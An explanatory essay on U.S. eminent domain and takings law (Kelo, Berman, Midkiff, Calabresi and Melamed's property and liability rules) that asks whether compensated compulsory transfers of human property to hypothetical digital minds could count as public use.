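# Just compensation in eminent domain law as a model for compensated transfers of human property to digital minds

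## What is eminent domain, and why consider it for digital minds?

Eminent domain is the power of a state to take private property for public use without the owner's consent, in return for payment. Lawyers call using this power condemnation, and governments have condemned land for highways, canals, drains, parks and public buildings. In the United States, the main limit on this power is the final clause of the Fifth Amendment, in force since 1791. The National Constitution Center's *Fifth Amendment* quotes it: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation."

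The Takings Clause limits the power of eminent domain but does not expressly grant it. *Kohl v. United States* (1875) was apparently the first case in which the Supreme Court explicitly recognised that the federal government has this power. The Court reasoned that a duty to pay for taken property implies a right to take it on payment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) says that the states have the same power because they are sovereign, and that the Court applies the clause to them through the Fourteenth Amendment.

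A digital mind is a computer-based system with interests that matter morally for its own sake. Researchers dispute whether any exists now, but some moral philosophers argue that such minds could gain far more from land, energy or hardware than people do. If these philosophers are right, a government might one day face calls to transfer human property to digital minds over the owners' objections. Eminent domain is a long-established practice of forced transfer with payment, and courts and legislatures have worked out who may take property, for what purpose and at what price.

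### How a condemnation proceeds

An official first needs legal authority to take property. Under the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by condemnation* (2023), a federal officer authorized to acquire real estate for a public building or another public use may condemn it if the officer believes that doing so is necessary or advantageous to the government. Congress sometimes adds conditions. Before condemning land for an interstate highway, the Secretary of Transportation must have a request from the state, find that the state cannot get the land in time by itself, and get the state to agree to pay part of the cost. The Department of Justice's *Land Acquisition Section* brings all condemnation suits on behalf of the United States.

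Before going to court, the agency should try to buy the property. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, it has the property appraised, gives the owner a chance to accompany the appraiser, and then promptly offers the full amount it believes to be just compensation. The offer may not be lower than the agency's approved appraisal of fair market value. Agencies also may not hurry or delay a case to force an agreement on price, and they should give 90 days' written notice before anyone has to leave a home, business or farm (FindLaw, 2024). Congress made these policies for agencies to follow "to the greatest extent practicable", which leaves them some discretion.

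If the talks fail, the government files a complaint under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 71.1, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title IX. Special Proceedings (Rules 71.1-76)*. The complaint names the land itself as a defendant, along with at least one of its owners. It states the authority for the taking, the intended use, the property and the interest the government wants, which may be full title or something smaller such as a right of way. The owner then has 21 days from receiving notice to answer with every objection to the taking. Any objection left out of the answer is lost, and an owner who doesn't answer is treated as consenting to the taking. Even an owner who never answered may present evidence on the price at trial and share in the award.

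An owner who wants to keep the property can argue at this stage that the taking serves no public use. This argument rarely succeeds in federal court, because judges read "public use" as public purpose and defer heavily to legislatures on what counts as one. In 1908, the Supreme Court said it could recall no case in which it had struck down, under the Fourteenth Amendment, a taking that a state court had upheld as a public use. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it accepted economic development as a public purpose.

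The remaining dispute is usually over the price. The judge sets it unless one side demands a jury. Even then, the judge may appoint a three-person commission instead, for instance because of the character or quantity of the land. The usual measure is fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is under compulsion.

Payment and transfer of title can then happen in either order. On the slower route, the court sets the price, the government pays it, and title passes. The government may drop the case without the court's permission until the hearing on price begins, provided it has taken neither title nor possession. On the faster route, the government files a declaration of taking and deposits its own estimate of just compensation with the court. Title passes immediately, which can be well before the court sets the price, and the owner then has a right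 to money instead of the land. An appeal does not delay the transfer. If the court later sets a price above the estimate, the government pays the difference with interest. If the price is lower, an owner who has already drawn the deposit must repay the excess.

### Takings, purchases, taxes and regulations

In a voluntary purchase, the owner can refuse any price and keep the property. A sale that follows an agency's offer is only partly voluntary, because the seller knows that refusing may lead to court.

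A tax creates a debt in money for everyone who falls under a general rule, and the government owes the individual taxpayer no equivalent in return. A taking applies to a particular owner's asset, and the payment should leave that owner about as wealthy as before. A fully compensated taking therefore moves the asset without redistributing wealth from the owner, and whoever funds the payment bears the cost. A hypothetical policy of shifting wealth in general from humans to digital minds would resemble taxation. Eminent domain would be the closer model only if the minds needed some specific thing that a human owned, such as a site with a good power supply.

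Regulation leaves the owner with title but rules out some uses of the property, and the government usually pays nothing for this. In 1922, however, in a case about a Pennsylvania statute against mining coal where the ground might sink under people's homes, the Supreme Court held that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking. The Congressional Research Service describes the tests the Court has since developed. A permanent physical occupation is a taking however small it is, and in 1982 about one and a half cubic feet of cable television equipment on an apartment building was enough. A rule that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is also a taking, unless the restriction was already part of the owner's title. In other cases, judges weigh the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. New York City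 paid nothing when it refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 53-story office tower on top, in part because the terminal could still earn a reasonable return. If the government has taken property in any of these ways without filing a case, the owner can sue for compensation, a claim known as inverse condemnation.

### Property rules and liability rules

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the standard economic answer to why a buyer should ever be able to override a seller. It separates who holds an entitlement from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, the entitlement moves only with its holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone else may take it by paying a price set by a third party such as a court, even if the holder objects that the price is too low. A property rule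 can protect a house against a neighbour who wants to buy it, while a liability rule protects the same house against a government that takes it by eminent domain.

Their example is a tract of land called Guidacres, which is divided equally among 1,000 owners. A nearby town of 100,000 people wants to turn it into a park, and each citizen would pay $100 on average, or $10,000,000 in total. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, so the land is worth $8,000,000 to its owners and the park would create a surplus of $2,000,000. But the park may never be built. Each owner has a reason to hide how little they would accept and hold out for a share of the surplus, and if they ask for more than $10,000 on average, the total exceeds what the town would pay. The citizens also have a reason to understate what the park is worth to them and let others pay. Having a court set the price of every parcel prevents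 owners from holding out, and taxing the citizens prevents them from leaving the bill to others.

Voluntary deals might succeed, but at a cost. Calabresi and Melamed suppose that the town could keep free riders out of the park for $1,000,000 and persuade the owners to be honest about their land's value with $500,000 of advertising and cocktail parties. Added to the land's $8,000,000 value, this brings the total to $9,500,000, so the park would still go ahead because it is worth $10,000,000 to the townspeople. But if officials could have determined these values for less than $1,500,000, the town would have spent more than it needed to by relying on voluntary deals.

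The weakness of a liability rule is that the court setting the price can seldom tell how much the owner values the property. An owner who asks $12,000 when the neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000 may be bluffing, or may be attached to the land. Calabresi and Melamed accept that eminent domain therefore pays what land is worth "objectively", knowing that some owners will get too little and others too much. Their case for compulsion is strong when a buyer needs a thousand parcels, but much weaker when it needs only one, because a single buyer and a single seller can haggle.

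### Possible and actual compensation

Suppose a farm has a market value of $400,000, but the lowest price its owner would voluntarily accept, the reserve price, is $520,000. The extra $120,000 reflects subjective value, perhaps because the family has worked the land for generations, which no buyer would pay for. The farm is worth $2,000,000 to a project that would run digital minds on the site. Any price between $520,000 and $2,000,000 would suit both sides, so they would often agree on a sale without going to court. Compulsion becomes relevant if something blocks the deal. For instance, the project may also need forty adjoining farms, or the owner may hold out for nearly the whole gain.

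Economists often judge such a change by the Kaldor–Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they pay. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, the idea goes back to a 1939 note in which Nicholas Kaldor answered Roy Harrod. Harrod had argued that the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which hurt landlords, could be called a gain for the community only if everyone affected was treated as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied that there was no need to compare people's satisfaction, because it was enough that the gainers could more than make up the landlords' losses. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that Vilfredo Pareto had already argued in 1894 that compensation should count in economic policy only if it is actually paid.

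The farm shows how much hangs on the difference. Suppose that the project funds whatever the owner receives, and measure the owner's loss from the reserve price:

| Payment to the owner | Owner's position | Project's position | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$520,000 | +$2,000,000 | $1,480,000 |
| Market value ($400,000) | −$120,000 | +$1,600,000 | $1,480,000 |
| Reserve price ($520,000) | $0 | +$1,480,000 | $1,480,000 |

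The transfer passes the Kaldor–Hicks test in every row because the test depends only on the last column, so an outright seizure passes as well as a generous purchase. The test requires only that compensation be possible. A taking that pays the owner's full reserve price actually provides it, leaving the owner no worse off by their own reckoning. The ordinary legal measure puts the owner in the middle row, where they receive most of the compensation but are still $120,000 short.

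### Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

The case for giving digital minds a strong claim to resources comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much more from every sacrifice than others lose that utilitarians would seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick intended this as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might actually build something like it. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that derives far more well-being than a human does from the same resource.

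They describe nine routes. One is a lower cost of living. A digital mind needs no housing, food or medicine, and the price of computing hardware has fallen for decades. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. A second route is speed. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Extra speed requires more hardware, but one digital mind could keep turning wealth into additional life long after a human had run out of ways to do so. The most speculative of the three concerns the range of pleasure. Natural selection would have favored making pain more intense than pleasure, since an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few moments in a fire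 but can never gain as much from a single meal. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy that imbalance.

None of this is firmly established. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the research group Arb Research, objects that Shulman and Bostrom include rapid copying among their routes, even though a large population of digital minds need not use resources more efficiently than a small one. It also finds little evidence for the claim about living costs, and questions whether the most intense possible pleasure differs between conscious minds. The first objection is clearly right about copying, but it doesn't affect the other routes. The second is also reasonable, because the figure of ten minds for a year is an illustration, and nobody can yet measure what it costs to run a digital mind when none may exist.

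Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find the subject important were probably overrepresented. Respondents were much more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Their median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would have 7.5% of all digital welfare, and the most common answer was zero. That threshold concerns a single mind's capacity for welfare, so the answers are weak evidence about minds that have roughly human capacity but are very cheap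 to run.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) calls digital minds largely hypothetical for now but thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. Shiller counts systems that show outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. This standard is looser than the survey's.

Even if the premise is granted, it does not follow that anyone may transfer a person's property to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and rights as well as by results, often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as impermissible. Eminent domain does not fit neatly into either category, because officials redistribute someone else's property but the owner is paid. Shulman and Bostrom's remark does not address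 payment.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to use eminent domain for the benefit of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom's examples concern basic income, voting, limits on reproduction, and a division of resources that both groups could accept. The model is an analogy that still needs testing, and the farm example shows one difficulty. The Kaldor–Hicks test adds up money, whereas the super-beneficiary argument adds up well-being. A digital mind without money therefore contributes nothing to the project's $2,000,000, however good its life on the site would be, unless someone is willing to pay on its behalf.

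## May the state take from one private owner to benefit another?

The farm in the earlier example would pass from a family to a private project. In the United States, full payment alone would not make this transfer lawful, because the Fifth Amendment also requires that a taking be for a public use. Many American courts once read this requirement as a serious limit on transfers between private owners, but the limit is now weak, though it still exists.

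### From "use by the public" to "public purpose"

Early American states mostly condemned land for things the public could use, such as roads, ferries, canals and parks, but private businesses sometimes benefited too. Many states had Mill Acts, which let the owner of a water-powered grist mill flood land upstream in return for compensation. The earliest mills had a duty to serve the public, but later in the nineteenth century states gave the same right to private factories, and state courts disagreed about whether their constitutions allowed it. Justice Clarence Thomas recounts this history in his opinion in *Kelo v. City of New London*, which FindLaw reprints.

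In the mid-nineteenth century, many state courts held that "public use" meant use by the public. This standard was hard to apply, because judges had to decide what share of the public needed access to the property, and at what price. It also hindered projects that courts thought useful. According to *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court adopted a broader reading, "public purpose", when it began applying the Fifth Amendment to the states at the end of the century. In 1906, the Court let a mining company carry ore by aerial bucket line across someone else's land, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of "the inadequacy of use by the general public as a universal test."

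*Berman v. Parker* (1954) applied the broad reading to a whole neighbourhood. Congress had authorised redeveloping a poor district of Washington, D.C., where 64.3% of the dwellings were beyond repair, and some of the land would go to private owners. The owner of a department store objected that his own building was sound, and that making an area more attractive was not a public use. The justices unanimously ruled against him. They held that planners could justify the project for the district as a whole, not building by building. They also refused to judge whether the project was a good idea, because that was up to Congress.

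In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the land went directly from one set of private owners to another. The state and federal governments owned nearly 49% of Hawaii's land, and 72 private landowners held another 47%. On Oahu, the most urbanised island, 22 landowners held 72.5% of the privately ownable titles. Many residents leased their home sites because they could not buy them. The legislature concluded that this concentration was inflating land prices and harming the public, so it set up a scheme to condemn the landlords' titles and transfer them to the tenants. Other countries have also used compulsory purchase to redistribute land, but this was unusual for an American state.

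The Court upheld the scheme because it was "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose." A taking passes this test if a judge can think of a legitimate purpose that it might sensibly serve. But the Court said that a purely private taking would still be void.

The same reasoning covers property other than land. Also in 1984, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Court considered a federal law that let pesticide companies rely on data a competitor had already submitted. The later applicants benefited most directly, but the Court accepted that the law promoted competition in the pesticide market by helping them.

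### The New London case

In 1990, a Connecticut agency designated New London a "distressed municipality". In 1996, the federal government closed a naval centre there that had employed more than 1,500 people, and by 1998 the city's unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. That February, the drug company Pfizer announced that it would build a $300 million research facility next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood. Local planners hoped Pfizer would attract other businesses. A private nonprofit, the New London Development Corporation, drew up a plan for 90 acres that included a waterfront hotel, about 80 new homes, offices, shops, marinas and a riverside walk. The city expected the plan to create more than 1,000 jobs.

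Fort Trumbull had about 115 privately owned properties. The corporation bought most of the land it wanted, and in November 2000 it began condemning the rest in the city's name. Nine owners, who held 15 properties, sued. One was Susette Kelo, who had made extensive improvements to her house and prized its view of the water. Another, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed that any of the 15 properties was blighted or in poor condition. The city wanted them only because they were inside the plan's boundary. Four were on land meant for offices, and eleven were on a small parcel set aside for "park support". The city's lawyer conceded before the Supreme Court that this was vague and said the land might become parking.

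After a seven-day trial, a judge barred the city from taking the eleven properties on the vaguely described parcel, but not the four on the office land. Connecticut's highest court then allowed all of the takings. Three justices dissented, accepting that the plan had a public purpose but wanting clear and convincing evidence that the promised benefits would arrive. In June 2005, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city by five votes to four.

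Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the majority, began with two rules he called "perfectly clear". The state may not take A's property for the sole purpose of giving it to B, even if it pays A just compensation. But it may transfer property to a private company so that the public can use it, as when it condemns land for a railroad that must serve everyone. Neither rule settled the case, because the new occupants of Fort Trumbull would be private businesses with no duty to serve everyone, but the city claimed that its residents as a whole would gain.

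Stevens decided the case mainly by deferring to the city. Officials had held neighbourhood meetings, consultants had compared six alternative proposals, and a state statute expressly allowed condemnation for economic development. He concluded that judges should assess such a plan as a whole, as in *Berman*, instead of asking whether the city needed to take each house. Governments had long promoted economic development, and he saw no principled way to distinguish it from the farming and mining projects the Court had already approved. He also refused to require "reasonable certainty" that the benefits would follow, because federal courts should not judge whether a policy is wise.

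Stevens added that a city may not use a public purpose as a pretext for helping a private party. He found no sign of that in New London, partly because nobody knew who the private tenants would be when the city adopted the plan. The owners warned that a city could now take one person's property and give it to another simply because the second would use it more productively and pay more tax. Stevens answered that the case did not involve such a one-to-one transfer outside an integrated plan. A transfer like that would look suspicious, he wrote, but the Court could deal with it if it came up. For the farm in the example, much would therefore depend on whether it was part of a wider public plan or the only property sought for the private project.

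Justice Anthony Kennedy gave the majority its fifth vote and wrote separately about pretext. He wrote that a court should strike down a taking if the evidence clearly shows that officials meant to favour a particular private party and that any public benefit was incidental or a pretext. A judge who hears a plausible accusation of favouritism should examine the record, while presuming that the government acted reasonably. The trial judge in New London had done this. The state had committed large sums before most of the private beneficiaries were known, and officials had reviewed several plans and chosen a developer from a group of applicants. Kennedy left open stricter review for some transfers where the risk of hidden favouritism is especially high, but did not say which.

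### Why a more productive use may not be enough

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the main dissent. She accepted *Berman* and *Midkiff*, but read both as cases about removing a harm. In Washington, the harm was blight caused by extreme poverty, and in Hawaii it was a land oligopoly caused by extreme wealth. Ending the existing use of the property was itself the public benefit, so it didn't matter that private people ended up owning it. But the houses in Fort Trumbull were harming nobody, and New London wanted to replace them only because it expected the new use to be more valuable.

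O'Connor argued that almost any taking could be upheld on this basis, because nearly every lawful use of land brings the public some incidental benefit and few owners can say they already make the most productive use of their property. A state could replace a Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton, or a farm with a factory. She did not trust the majority's safeguards, because although New London had planned carefully, nothing in the Court's reasoning required other cities to do the same. She also did not think examining officials' motives would help, since the owner loses the house and the public gets the same side benefits whatever the officials intended.

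The objection is especially strong against the argument for super-beneficiaries. That argument rests on how much more a digital mind would gain, not on any harm that people do with their property. If a greater gain were enough to justify a taking, it would justify taking property from any human owner, however well they used it. A homeowner in New London could at least hope that the city would never find a more valuable use for her plot, but a human competing with a super-beneficiary would lose every such comparison.

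The digital minds would not be secure either. Suppose the state gives a site to one of them, and a few years later engineers design another that gets twice as much well-being from the same power supply. The reason for the first transfer would then support taking the site from the first mind and giving it to the new one.

Paying more would not answer O'Connor's objection, because public use and just compensation are separate conditions. The owners in New London objected in principle to losing their homes for the benefit of other private owners, and were not holding out for a higher price. The farm family in the example could likewise receive its full reserve price of $520,000 and still say that the state had no good reason to force the transfer.

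O'Connor's distinction is less firm than it looks, however, because a legislature can often describe a missed benefit as a harm. If humans one day owned nearly all the land and hardware that digital minds needed, a legislature might call that concentration harmful, as Hawaii's did with land ownership, and cite *Midkiff*. It would still have to identify some damage, such as a housing or energy market that no longer worked, rather than just claim that digital minds would benefit more from the property. Damage to the digital minds themselves would count only if they were part of the public.

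Kennedy objected that a flat ban on takings for economic development would block many projects that greatly benefit the public. He had a point, because owners can hold out against a useful private project as easily as against a public park. But the holdout problem does little to justify taking property merely because the recipient would enjoy it more.

Thomas joined O'Connor's dissent but would have gone much further. He concluded that the government may take property only if it will own the property itself or give the public a legal right to use it. Founding-era dictionaries mainly defined the noun "use" as the act of employing something. He argued that the word has this narrow meaning in the two other places it appears in the Constitution, which concern import duties that go to the Treasury and money for armies. When the framers meant something broader, they wrote "general Welfare".

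Thomas acknowledged that "use" could also mean help or convenience, so the dictionaries alone do not settle the question. He also cited the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that the law would not allow the least violation of private property, even for the good of the whole community. Blackstone said the public could obtain land only by fully compensating the owner, as one individual dealing with another. A court that adopted Thomas's test would have to reconsider *Berman* and *Midkiff*, which he thought were wrongly decided. It would also reject a transfer to a private project for digital minds, however much well-being it created, unless the public had a right to use the site.

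Both dissenters expected the losses to fall on people with little political power. Thomas pointed out that more than 97% of the people removed in the project behind *Berman* were black. Of the families of known race that urban renewal displaced between 1949 and 1963, 63% were nonwhite. These figures support the prediction, but they also count against O'Connor's position, because she would still have allowed the clearance in *Berman*. Limiting takings to property whose use is harmful does not protect poor owners if officials tend to find harm in poor neighbourhoods.

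### The aftermath of *Kelo*

Michigan's highest court rejected takings of this kind before the US Supreme Court approved them. In 1981, it had let Detroit condemn Poletown, a working-class immigrant neighbourhood, for a General Motors assembly plant. A dissenting judge warned that no home or business would be safe if someone else could put the land to a more profitable use. The court overruled that decision in *County of Wayne v. Hathcock* (2004), relying on the state constitution. *Kelo* did not undo this because, as Stevens stressed, states can set stricter limits than the federal minimum.

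Many states then did so. The Institute for Justice's *Can the government take your property just to hand it over* counts 47 states that made such takings harder through legislation, constitutional amendments or court decisions. The Institute, the law firm that represented Kelo, includes both weak and strong reforms in that total. A state can forbid takings for economic development but still allow them in areas that officials declare blighted. In March 2025, the Institute for Justice (2025) was defending business owners in Missouri against blight designations that would let their city transfer their property to developers. It was also representing homeowners in Mississippi, where officials had secretly declared their neighbourhood blighted and state law gave them no way to challenge the decision.

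New London's planned development was never built because the developer could not get financing and abandoned the project, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Kelo v. New London*. Twenty years after the ruling, the Institute for Justice (2025) described the neighbourhood as mostly vacant. A community centre that would pay no taxes was under construction, and the city was offering millions of dollars in tax incentives to attract a private developer.

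The three Connecticut dissenters wanted courts to test a city's predictions, and the failed project shows what can happen when courts decline to do so, although one case cannot show that such takings usually fail. Predictions about the well-being of digital minds would be even harder to test, because anyone can see whether an office block has been built, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a digital mind has gained.

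The most direct attempt to have *Kelo* overruled came from New York. Central Utica Building wanted a competitor's land for a parking lot to serve its medical office building. It asked the Oneida County Industrial Development Agency to condemn the land, which belonged to Bowers Development, and hand it over, and the agency agreed. According to the Cato Institute's *Bowers Development LLC v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*, a state court upheld the taking because easing parking and traffic congestion was a conceivable public purpose. The case came very close to the one-to-one transfer that Stevens had left undecided, since the agency knew who would receive the land.

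The owner's legal team asked the Supreme Court to take the case in the Institute for Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024). According to SCOTUSblog's *Bowers Development, LLC v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*, the questions were whether judges must look harder at a taking for a specific private owner when there is no comprehensive redevelopment plan, and whether the Court should overrule *Kelo*. The team argued that lower courts disagreed about *Kelo*'s limits and that New York's courts treated evidence of pretext as legally irrelevant, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Has an Opportunity To Correct Its Kelo Eminent Domain*. If that description is accurate, Kennedy's test gives owners in New York very little protection.

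The Court declined to hear the case on March 24, 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Case that Might Have Led to Overruling* (2025) notes that nobody outside the Court knows why. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the question about one-to-one transfers remains open. *Kelo* was still in force in June 2026, when the Independent Institute's *Kelo's Legacy* (2026) called for tighter limits on eminent domain on the ruling's twenty-first anniversary.

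### A power line for data centres

Some current disputes over compulsory access to land involve computing. In December 2024, the power company PSEG asked Maryland's Public Service Commission for permission to build the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a 67-mile transmission line through three counties. The regional grid operator had chosen PSEG for the job. In its application, PSEG warned of a dangerously overloaded grid, especially as more data centres go up in Northern Virginia, according to The Daily Record (2026). The Baltimore Banner reports that the line would cost $424 million. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Court upholds eminent domain for MPRP in Maryland* says it would need a 150-foot-wide strip across more than 400 properties, including farmland and old-growth forest.

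PSEG first had to survey the land, because the commission wanted environmental data before deciding. The company offered owners $1,000 each for access, but more than 100 refused, and PSEG sued them in April 2025. The owners argued that PSEG had no right to enter their land before the state had approved the line. Judge Adam Abelson disagreed in June, partly because the commission could not evaluate the project without the surveys. He ordered the owners to let surveyors in on at least 24 hours' notice, as reported in Conduit Street's *Federal Judge Grants PSEG Access To Private Land for Power Line Surveys* (2025).

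A federal appeals court upheld the order in August 2026, writing that PSEG would have "no viable path" to a construction certificate if it had to get one before doing the surveys (Condon, 2026, *Surveys for Piedmont power line can continue, appellate court rules*). Some residents kept resisting. Abelson held one in contempt, ordered her to pay $2,000, and let U.S. marshals accompany surveyors onto a handful of properties. In November, a group of landowners asked the Supreme Court to intervene (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court urged to protect homeowners' property rights re data case*).

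These rulings concern surveys only. PSEG does not yet have permission to build the line or to acquire private land for it, and the commission expects the final briefs in February 2027. Opponents call the project an extension cable for Virginia's data centres, while PSEG says the line will prevent blackouts across the region. If the company tries to condemn land, it will probably have a stronger public-use argument than New London had. A power line that serves every customer on the grid resembles a railroad that must carry all comers, so a court might well uphold the taking even without *Kelo*.

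That argument becomes harder to make as the data centres' share of the electricity grows. In Georgia, a utility wants more than 300 parcels for a new power line and estimates that 70–80% of the power will help serve data centres, according to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home to help power AI*. The rest would meet growing demand from homes and other businesses. Nineteenth-century judges struggled with a similar question in deciding how much of the public must have access to condemned property. Condemning a house and giving the site directly to a data-centre company would be closer to *Kelo*, since the company would not have to serve everyone. In both states, the case for the line rests on the needs of the people and businesses that use electricity, not on any benefit to the computers themselves.

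## Could benefit to digital minds count as a public use?

A legislature that wanted to take land to benefit digital minds would have to explain why the taking serves a public purpose. It could argue that the minds are members of the public, that people have their own interest in how well the minds live, or that people would gain indirectly through economic growth or peace between humans and AI systems. No American court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments, so the best guide is how judges have treated other unusual beneficiaries.

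### Digital minds as members of the public

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties, including a corporation. American law does not give AI systems this status. The Fifth Amendment doesn't define the public or say that only legal persons belong to it. But a court would have little basis for including beings in the public that cannot own property or bring a lawsuit, and would probably leave the question to legislatures.

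Some legislatures have already answered this question. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022. By September 2026, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and, most recently, Tennessee had enacted one. Tennessee's SB 837 passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that it excludes AI systems from the state's definitions of "human being," "life," and "natural person."

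Other bills would declare that AI systems have no inner life. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025–2026) would declare them "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* (2026), which closely follows *HB 1462* (2025), would class them as "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law and deny them any form of personhood. The Oklahoma House passed a similar ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). None of these bills had become law by September.

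The enacted bans change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood through case law. Many supporters worry that companies would otherwise blame their software for accidents. The bans have no expiry date, but a legislature can repeal them, and the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's ban in court. A state also cannot decide what "public use" means in the federal Constitution, or stop Congress from giving digital minds some legal status.

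Corporations are legal persons without being conscious, but O'Keefe (2018), in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds*, concluded that they probably do not provide a useful analogy for digital minds. As AI Frontiers points out, one difference is that penalties on a corporation ultimately work through humans who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders.

Even if digital minds counted as part of the public, that would not justify every taking on their behalf, just as a city could not give Susette Kelo's house to a neighbour merely because the neighbour would enjoy it more. A legislature would still need a purpose that covered digital minds as a group, such as breaking up concentrated ownership, as Hawaii did. It would also have to deal with copying. AI Frontiers warns that a single company could gain voting power by creating very large numbers of digital persons,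 and a company could likewise enlarge the "public" that would benefit from its own site.

### The human public's interest in their welfare

The government already takes property to benefit beings that are not persons. In the early 1960s, it was expanding a refuge for migratory birds in Mississippi and wanted to include a swamp where the Swan Lake Hunting Club owned the hunting rights. The government condemned those rights for $37,000, a sum both sides accepted, but the club disputed the taking itself. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the taking in *Swan Lake Hunting Club v. United States* (1967).

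The club conceded that a refuge closed to all hunters would be a public use, but argued that this use was private because the government planned to let the public hunt on part of the land. The court replied that a private use does not defeat a taking if it is incidental to a public one. It considered the hunting incidental, partly because Congress allowed it on no more than 40% of a refuge and only where it was compatible with the refuge's main purpose. The court said that this purpose, preserving waterfowl, was undoubtedly a legitimate public one.

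The court relied on the public's interest in preserving the birds and did not mention any interest of the birds. It cited the country's treaty duty to preserve migratory waterfowl, and *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court treated their protection as a national interest. The treaty in that case described the birds as valuable as food and because they ate insects that damage plants. The refuge also allowed hunting, so it protected a population that people valued, not each bird for its own sake.

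The public's interest does not have to be material. In 1896, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to condemn land to preserve the Gettysburg battlefield, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *History of the Federal Use of Eminent Domain*. If people's wish to remember a battle can justify a taking, their wish that digital minds live well might justify one too.

This argument does not require digital minds to be persons, since ducks are not persons either. A ban on personhood for digital minds, like Tennessee's, would therefore not defeat it. The wording proposed in Ohio and Missouri would be a bigger obstacle, because officials could hardly take land for the welfare of systems that state law declared unable to feel anything.

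Scientific doubt about whether digital minds are conscious would be less of an obstacle in federal court. The majority in *Kelo* declined to require reasonable certainty that a plan would deliver its benefits, so a legislature might not have to prove that the minds were conscious. The doubt is still much greater than it was for the refuge, where officials could count the birds.

*Swan Lake* is weaker support than it appears, because the club conceded public purpose, the issue that matters most for digital minds. The judges therefore never had to explain why a benefit to animals is a public purpose, or how far the principle extends. Someone who opposed a taking for digital minds would contest the issue, and could argue that a data centre full of digital minds, unlike a refuge, does not preserve a natural resource the whole country shares.

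The argument also gives no independent weight to how much the minds would gain. Suppose a site would give one digital mind a thousand times the well-being that a human family gets from it. Under the argument, that difference matters only if human voters and their representatives care about it. A legislature could choose a modest home for a few minds that people had grown fond of over a site that would produce far more well-being for minds nobody knew.

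Even for wildlife, the federal government seldom forces owners to sell land. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Land Protection Policy*, the agency usually buys from willing sellers. It condemns land only in a few situations, such as to establish who owns it, or to settle a price dispute when the owner is willing to go to court. A similar agency for digital minds could do the same, especially since a computing site can often go in more than one place.

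### Takings for people in need

A site for digital minds would benefit a limited group, as a homeless shelter does. *From Kelo to Grants Pass v. Johnson* (Been and Chang, 2025) examines whether American cities may condemn land to house homeless people. More than 770,000 people in the United States were homeless on a single night in January 2024, over a third of them sleeping in places such as vehicles and parks.

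Such housing fails most of the narrow tests for public use that scholars have proposed. Private organisations usually own and run it, and only people who meet certain criteria may live there. It is not a public good in the economist's sense, because providers can turn people away and a bed can serve only one person at a time. It seldom requires many adjoining parcels, so the usual argument about holdouts does not obviously apply.

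Been and Chang reply that the law can create holdouts. Fair-housing rules, zoning and the need for nearby transport can leave a city with only a few suitable sites, whose owners can then demand very high prices. Been and Chang also describe "hold-inclined" owners, who would gladly sell but are afraid of angering their neighbours. Condemnation gives these owners an excuse. Been, a former deputy mayor of New York, saw some of these pressures at first hand. In 2016, opponents of a planned shelter in Queens marched to the home of the hotel owner involved.

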